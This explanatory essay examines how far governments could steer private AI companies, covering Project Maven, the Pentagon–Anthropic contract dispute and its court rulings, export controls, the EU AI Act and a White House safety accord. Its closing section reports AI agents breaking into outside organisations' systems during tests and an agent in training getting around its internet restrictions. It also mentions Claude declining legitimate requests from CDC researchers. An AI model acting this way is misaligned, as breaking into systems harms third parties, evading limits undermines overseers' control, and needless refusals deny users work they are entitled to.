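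Courts also limited the state's power over private companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he had to give them back, even though the steel companies were among the most important suppliers to the war and the government was one of their largest customers. Congress could have authorized the seizure but had not.

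Fischer and colleagues deliberately left new laws out of their review. They noted that Congress could greatly expand the government's powers if lawmakers were worried enough, and that a president has stronger powers in a war or crisis. The low ratings in the table therefore describe normal politics, and the review can't be used to predict how far the government would go if it were alarmed.

Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, was more optimistic about existing government powers. He thought the claim that AI is ungovernable was overstated, and considered the Defense Production Act one of the most important potential tools for governing it. Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine, in 2021, how the government would apply the act to AI, though they thought it might use the act to prioritize custom chips. Both could be right, since Baker was writing about what the law allowed,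 while Fischer and colleagues were predicting how officials would use it. By 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing guidelines were becoming the basis of the US administration's unofficial AI policy.

### Does the state come back?

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) expected the state's control over AI to grow. She studied technologies that have many uses and matter to both the economy and national security. Her model has three actors (the state, firms and researchers), each with its own goals, resources and constraints. She follows their relations through three phases: a technology emerges, companies sell it widely, and then the actors fight over who controls it.

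Leung tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She found that the state and companies usually start by helping each other, because the state wants advanced products and companies want research funding and a friendly market. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from passing it to foreign rivals. Companies that want to sell everywhere then come into conflict with the state.

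She placed AI in the second phase, which she dated from 2013. She predicted that AI companies would face tighter laws and more pressure to serve national defence, and that some would sell to the state with little conflict. She also expected researchers to lose political influence, although the employee protests of 2018 had made them look more powerful. She expected the state to have more desire and more capacity to control AI, through tools such as export controls.

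Leung's model is useful because it separates who invented a technology, which is fixed, from who controls it, which can change. Her evidence is weaker for AI than for the older cases. All three of those cases come from the United States, and the state played a much larger part in the early years of two of them than it did in AI's. Her aerospace case starts in 1957, the year of Sputnik, when the government had already been the industry's main customer for years. In cryptography, intelligence agencies had employed many of the leading experts. A government may find it harder to gain control of an industry that grew up mostly without it than to regain control of one it helped to build.

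The history of cryptography is also a reason not to assume that the state can control a technology. Officials tried hard to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, and today it is in almost every phone. The software was hard to contain because anyone could copy it, even though the state had started with most of the expertise.

### Rivals of the state, or its suppliers?

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2021) that the largest technology companies rival states for influence because they control the digital spaces where people work, talk and buy things. Governments can pass laws about those spaces, but the companies write the code and decide what happens there from minute to minute. His leading example was the response to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without orders from any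 official, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters.

A later case supports him better because it involved a war. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine needed Starlink but had no authority over the company, so a private owner decided where its military could operate.

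The political scientist Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* that states still have the police, the armies and the loyalty of most citizens, and that companies need them for protection. China had demonstrated its power over companies a year earlier, in November 2020, when its regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from completing the largest share sale in history two days before trading was due to start. Bremmer accepted that China had reasserted its authority, but he doubted that Western governments could do the same. Bremmer is right that companies can make important decisions before a government reacts. But the American companies made those decisions under laws that Congress could change, and its failure to change them does not show that it had lost the power to do so.

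Jack Poulson disputed the idea that technology companies were independent of the state. He had resigned from Google's research staff in 2018 over its plans for a censored search engine in China, and later founded Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that tracks government contracts. In 2020 he searched US procurement records, including subcontracts, which hide a technology company's name behind another supplier's. He found that since 2016 Microsoft had had more than 5,000 subcontracts with the Department of Defense and federal law enforcement agencies, Amazon more than 350 and Google more than 250. Poulson concluded that reports of a divide between Silicon Valley and the military were greatly exaggerated, although the protests over Maven had given many people the impression that the two were far apart.

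His data are good evidence that the companies were never purely civilian. Earlier, in 2003, the CIA's venture capital fund, In-Q-Tel, invested in the mapping company Keyhole, which Google bought the next year and whose software became Google Earth. But the number of contracts is weak evidence of how much the state could demand. Many were for ordinary software and cloud services, and a subcontract to supply an office program does not let the Pentagon choose what a research laboratory works on. Five thousand such subcontracts may give Microsoft more influence over the Pentagon than the Pentagon has over Microsoft, because replacing the software on hundreds of thousands of computers is slow and expensive.

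Poulson's evidence therefore supports the view that the state was a significant user of these companies' products, but it does little to show that the state directed their frontier research. Bremmer's examples show that companies can act without permission, especially against a state that has no authority over them. Neither supports the view that a government has no power over a technology developed by private companies based in its country.

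### The inference that survives

Private leadership reduced the state's influence in 2017, especially over what people built and how fast. The US government had not paid for most of the frontier work, so it could not choose the research problems, set the deadlines or count on seeing the results early. It could offer to fund work on other problems, and university researchers might accept, but DeepMind and OpenAI did not need the money.

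The government had much more influence over who could obtain AI and what they could use it for. It could restrict exports and foreign ownership under existing law, and Congress could license or forbid particular uses whether or not the government had invented the technology. Most of these powers work better for preventing something than for making it happen. For example, a government can more easily stop a company from selling a chip to China than make reluctant engineers design a better one for the Air Force.

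A state's influence over AI companies depends on where the companies, their suppliers and their customers are. The United States had authority over most of the leading companies, and China over its own. Britain had DeepMind's laboratory in London, but DeepMind's owner was American. Most countries had only customers, and American private leadership often made them dependent on a foreign company and on the government that could regulate it.

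## What happened when states tried to steer AI companies?

A government's power over a company is hard to judge until the company refuses it something. Chinese firms seldom refuse their government in public, so most of the useful cases come from the United States and Europe. Since 2018, officials there have tried contracts, threats, export controls, laws and a voluntary agreement. Some of these changed what people used AI for, and others changed who could get it. Very few changed what researchers built, and the clearest exception did so unintentionally.

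### Google and Project Maven

Google began working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone video programme, in 2017 and said nothing about it publicly. Gizmodo reported the contract in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review.

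The Pentagon could offer Google little besides money, and the amount was small for a company of its size. Leaked e-mails showed that some managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, which would have been about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. Google's staff had more leverage, because rival companies were eager to hire them. In June 2018 Google told them that it would finish the contract but not renew it in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, but allowed other military work.

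The protest changed who supplied Maven, but had little lasting effect on the military's use of AI. Other companies took over, chiefly the data analysis firm Palantir, which in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

Google later returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. When employees occupied Google offices in April 2024 over a contract with the Israeli government, the company fired about 50 people. The 2018 protesters probably succeeded partly because Google was giving up so little.

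### What researchers would work on

Fewer than one in twenty of Google's employees signed the Maven letter, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, provides better evidence. It reports a survey from autumn 2019, the year after the letter, of 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents had the most trust in scientific and international organisations to develop AI in the public interest, moderate trust in Western technology companies, and very little in national militaries.

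In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers' objections to military work depended on its purpose. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Only about 17% of those invited took part, and people who cared about ethics may have been more likely to respond. A smaller CSET survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States found that only about a quarter felt negative about Pentagon-funded work.

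The need for researchers' consent therefore limits particular uses of AI more than it limits military work in general. Their consent also matters more in AI than in older industries, because a few hundred people have skills that the state can't easily replace. But both surveys took place before ChatGPT made AI companies rich and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley. Researchers can also state an objection without giving anything up, and most of the Google employees who opposed Maven did not resign.

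### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By 2025 the leading laboratories wanted the Pentagon's business, and four of them, including Anthropic, accepted agreements worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models to military work. The sums were again small for the companies. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

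The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic was already supplying American defence and intelligence agencies, which had used its language model, Claude, since 2024 and a special version for national security since March 2025. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic could not enforce those two limits technically, because it could neither see what the military asked Claude nor change the model once the military had it.

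In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance laws predated AI's ability to combine so much information about one person. He and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

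The Pentagon had a serious argument, because Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and officers don't usually ask a supplier's permission to use equipment they have bought. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. That is impractical in a war. But a company can normally choose its terms of sale, and a customer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

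Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that the company was both too dangerous to use and essential.

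Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract, because Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power.

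The government's lawyers later defended a much narrower restriction. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said the designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system.

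### Two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace".

In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Officials also later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Neither fact suggests that they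 thought the company was a saboteur.

MeriTalk reported that the ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The ruling didn't require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and the Pentagon could still lawfully change suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and thought the financial risk to one company was relatively contained. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

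The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The 2010 law at issue in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law at issue in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing such a risk. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted that training as manipulation even though the company meant well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

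The two courts also read the same events differently. Claude had declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority in Washington treated this as a sign of what might happen in combat. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation overseas. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told officials he had no objection.

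The majority was right that a buyer cannot tell from a trained model's weights how it will behave, and that a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. But Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's own tests before deployment would not catch such refusals. Every major developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of the law would let the Pentagon exclude almost any of them, not just Anthropic.

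The Washington case was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked all the appeals court's active judges to rehear it, according to an October report (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The administration replied that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

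Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Contractors need to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The rest of the government may use it, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode.

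### What the Pentagon got

The Pentagon gained the power to exclude Anthropic and seems to have used it, but it did not get Claude without limits. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes the interview, also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The Pentagon evidently found Claude hard to replace quickly.

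Anthropic lost a customer and some legal certainty. In March it had told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Eight months later investors were willing to value it at close to $2 trillion, so exclusion from defence work had not done it severe damage. The company might have fared much worse if the courts had let Hegseth's original ban on all business with military contractors stand.

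OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July, OpenAI said in published principles that its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very much like what Anthropic had asked for. But the contract language that OpenAI released earlier in the year allowed use for all lawful purposes, and ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. If that wording still applies, the Pentagon could relax the limit on weapons by changing its own policy.

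Purchasing thus gave the state influence over the terms on which the military uses AI. That influence came more from the number of suppliers than from the size of the contracts. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, as the Pentagon did after Google left Maven. If only one company refuses, another does the work instead, so changing the work itself would require all the leading companies to refuse the same thing or Congress to forbid it. Some of the companies' employees agree with one another more than their employers do. People from OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

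There is little sign that the dispute has affected research. It still could, because the D.C. Circuit's majority objected to Anthropic's contract and also to how it trained Claude. A developer that wants defence sales now has a reason to train models that refuse less.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have been the most direct form of control, but he did not carry out the threat. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and it gives the president three main powers. He can require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others, which the Pentagon does about 300,000 times a year for ordinary military supplies. He can also pay companies to expand production and demand information about the state of an industry.

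The government probably could not have used the first power to obtain an unrestricted Claude. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were part of its regular terms, and that it did not sell a Claude without them. The government could have replied that the act also gives the president the broader power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. No court has settled the question for AI.

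Only the third power has had a documented effect on the leading developers. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with the results of their safety tests and the measures they took to protect the model's weights. A common estimate is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, would therefore pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. No known model had done so when Biden signed the order.

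Biden's order gave officials earlier notice of powerful models, but it didn't let them stop a training run or change what went into it. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that Congress had never meant the Defense Production Act for this purpose. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024, but they had not taken effect when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

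Within five years of Fischer and colleagues' sceptical review, one administration had used the act to collect information and another had threatened to use it to obtain a model. Both actions depended on who was president, and neither has led to a lasting rule.

### Chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The aim was to slow China's development of AI for military purposes. American officials had far more power here than over AI software, since Nvidia designed nearly all the best chips, and the factories that made them relied on American technology. The rule used a score:

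score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

It covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Chips that communicate slowly are less useful for training large models, because the training requires many chips to work together.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed just within the rule. The H800 calculated almost as fast as the banned H100, which scored about 15,800, but communicated more slowly. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about communication speed, so the rule covered the H800 too. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored about 2,400, half the limit, but had fast memory that made it good at running trained models.

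The Trump administration then loosened the policy. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the original limit. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case.

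Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for this, arguing that the controls were helping Chinese chip makers replace Nvidia. The company could not refuse the controls, but it regained some lost sales by redesigning its products and some by persuading the president. The Chinese government then limited the effect of the loosening by discouraging purchases. In February 2026, Nvidia said that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them.

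Export controls have done more than any other government measure to determine who can get frontier hardware. Smugglers still took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, according to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

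The controls also affected research in ways their designers had not intended. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the slower-communicating H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and wrote code to hide the delays. They might have sought some of these savings anyway, because efficient training saves money. But the American government had created the particular problem they were solving, and they published their solution for anyone to use.

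### Laws with penalties

Outside China, the European Union has the broadest legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

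The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue was a little over $400 billion in 2025, so the Commission could fine it about $12 billion, which is more leverage over Google than any government has through a purchasing contract.

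These powers have limits. The act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed. It also exempts models that exist only for scientific research. A developer can choose not to release a model in Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of Llama that could interpret images. The enforcement powers are so new that it is unclear whether the Commission would order a company to withdraw a leading model, especially when the American government has objected to European regulation of American technology companies.

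Congress has passed no comparable law, but several American states have. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which also requires safety plans and incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. Companies that write their own plans and report on themselves may be too lenient, which independent audits can help prevent. Illinois passed an audit law in July 2026.

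Officials have also begun to use general laws against AI companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, and the company called the suit unfair. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, began investigating several AI companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the commission is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives.

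Laws of this kind mostly affect the release of models. They also affect research a little, because they make developers spend time and money on tests they might have skipped. None of them requires developers to work on a particular research problem, and a company can comply fully while building the model it had planned.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration opposed a broad federal law on AI and tried persuasion instead. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme that let the government examine advanced models before release. On 29 September executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI went to the White House to sign a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four days earlier a court had upheld the administration's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

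Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that the monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the board would review the auditors' reports. The accord includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

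The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls in place and aim to hold the first board reviews.

The voluntary promises that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 give some idea of what to expect from the 2026 accord. They covered safety testing, security and other matters, and more companies joined later. Academic researchers compared the promises with what 16 companies had disclosed, and the average company scored just over half of the available points. Outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a broken promise or secrecy. The 2026 accord improves on this by providing for outside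 auditors, but the public will learn little if the auditors' reports go only to the companies' own boards.

The accord may also prepare companies for regulation. A company that has already hired auditors and written standards will find it easier to accept a law that requires them, but it could equally use the accord to argue that no law is necessary.

### Use, access and research

The table groups the results by what changed. It includes only effects that had appeared by early December 2026, not those that a law would permit.

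| Lever | What people use AI for | Who can get it | What researchers build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | Spread leading models through military work, mostly on the Pentagon's terms | Anthropic lost access to defence customers | No clear effect |
| Export controls | Little direct effect | Kept many advanced chips from Chinese companies | Pushed Chinese engineers towards more efficient training |
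| EU and state laws | Some limits on civilian uses | Some companies delayed or withheld products in Europe | More testing and documentation |
| Defense Production Act | None | None | None; officials received reports on large models for a time |
| White House accord | None yet | None yet | Promises of monitoring and audits |

Defence contracts had the most effect on how AI was used, and export controls had the most effect on who could get it. A government uses contracts to choose its own suppliers and export controls to choose its country's customers, and it can do both without understanding how a model works. None of these measures let officials steer research, because that would have required both knowing which lines of work were promising or dangerous before the companies did and having a way to make unwilling experts pursue or abandon them.

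### Companies that slowed down on their own

The companies themselves imposed the largest interruptions to frontier research in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, said in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

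OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered nearly all training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its limits.

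No official had ordered any of this, though the companies may have worried that an accident that hurt people would bring lawsuits and stricter laws. They also had commercial reasons to stop, because few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

These pauses interrupted the research itself, which governments' efforts had hardly affected. They were short, and the companies decided what to stop and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did not need a regulator's approval to do so.
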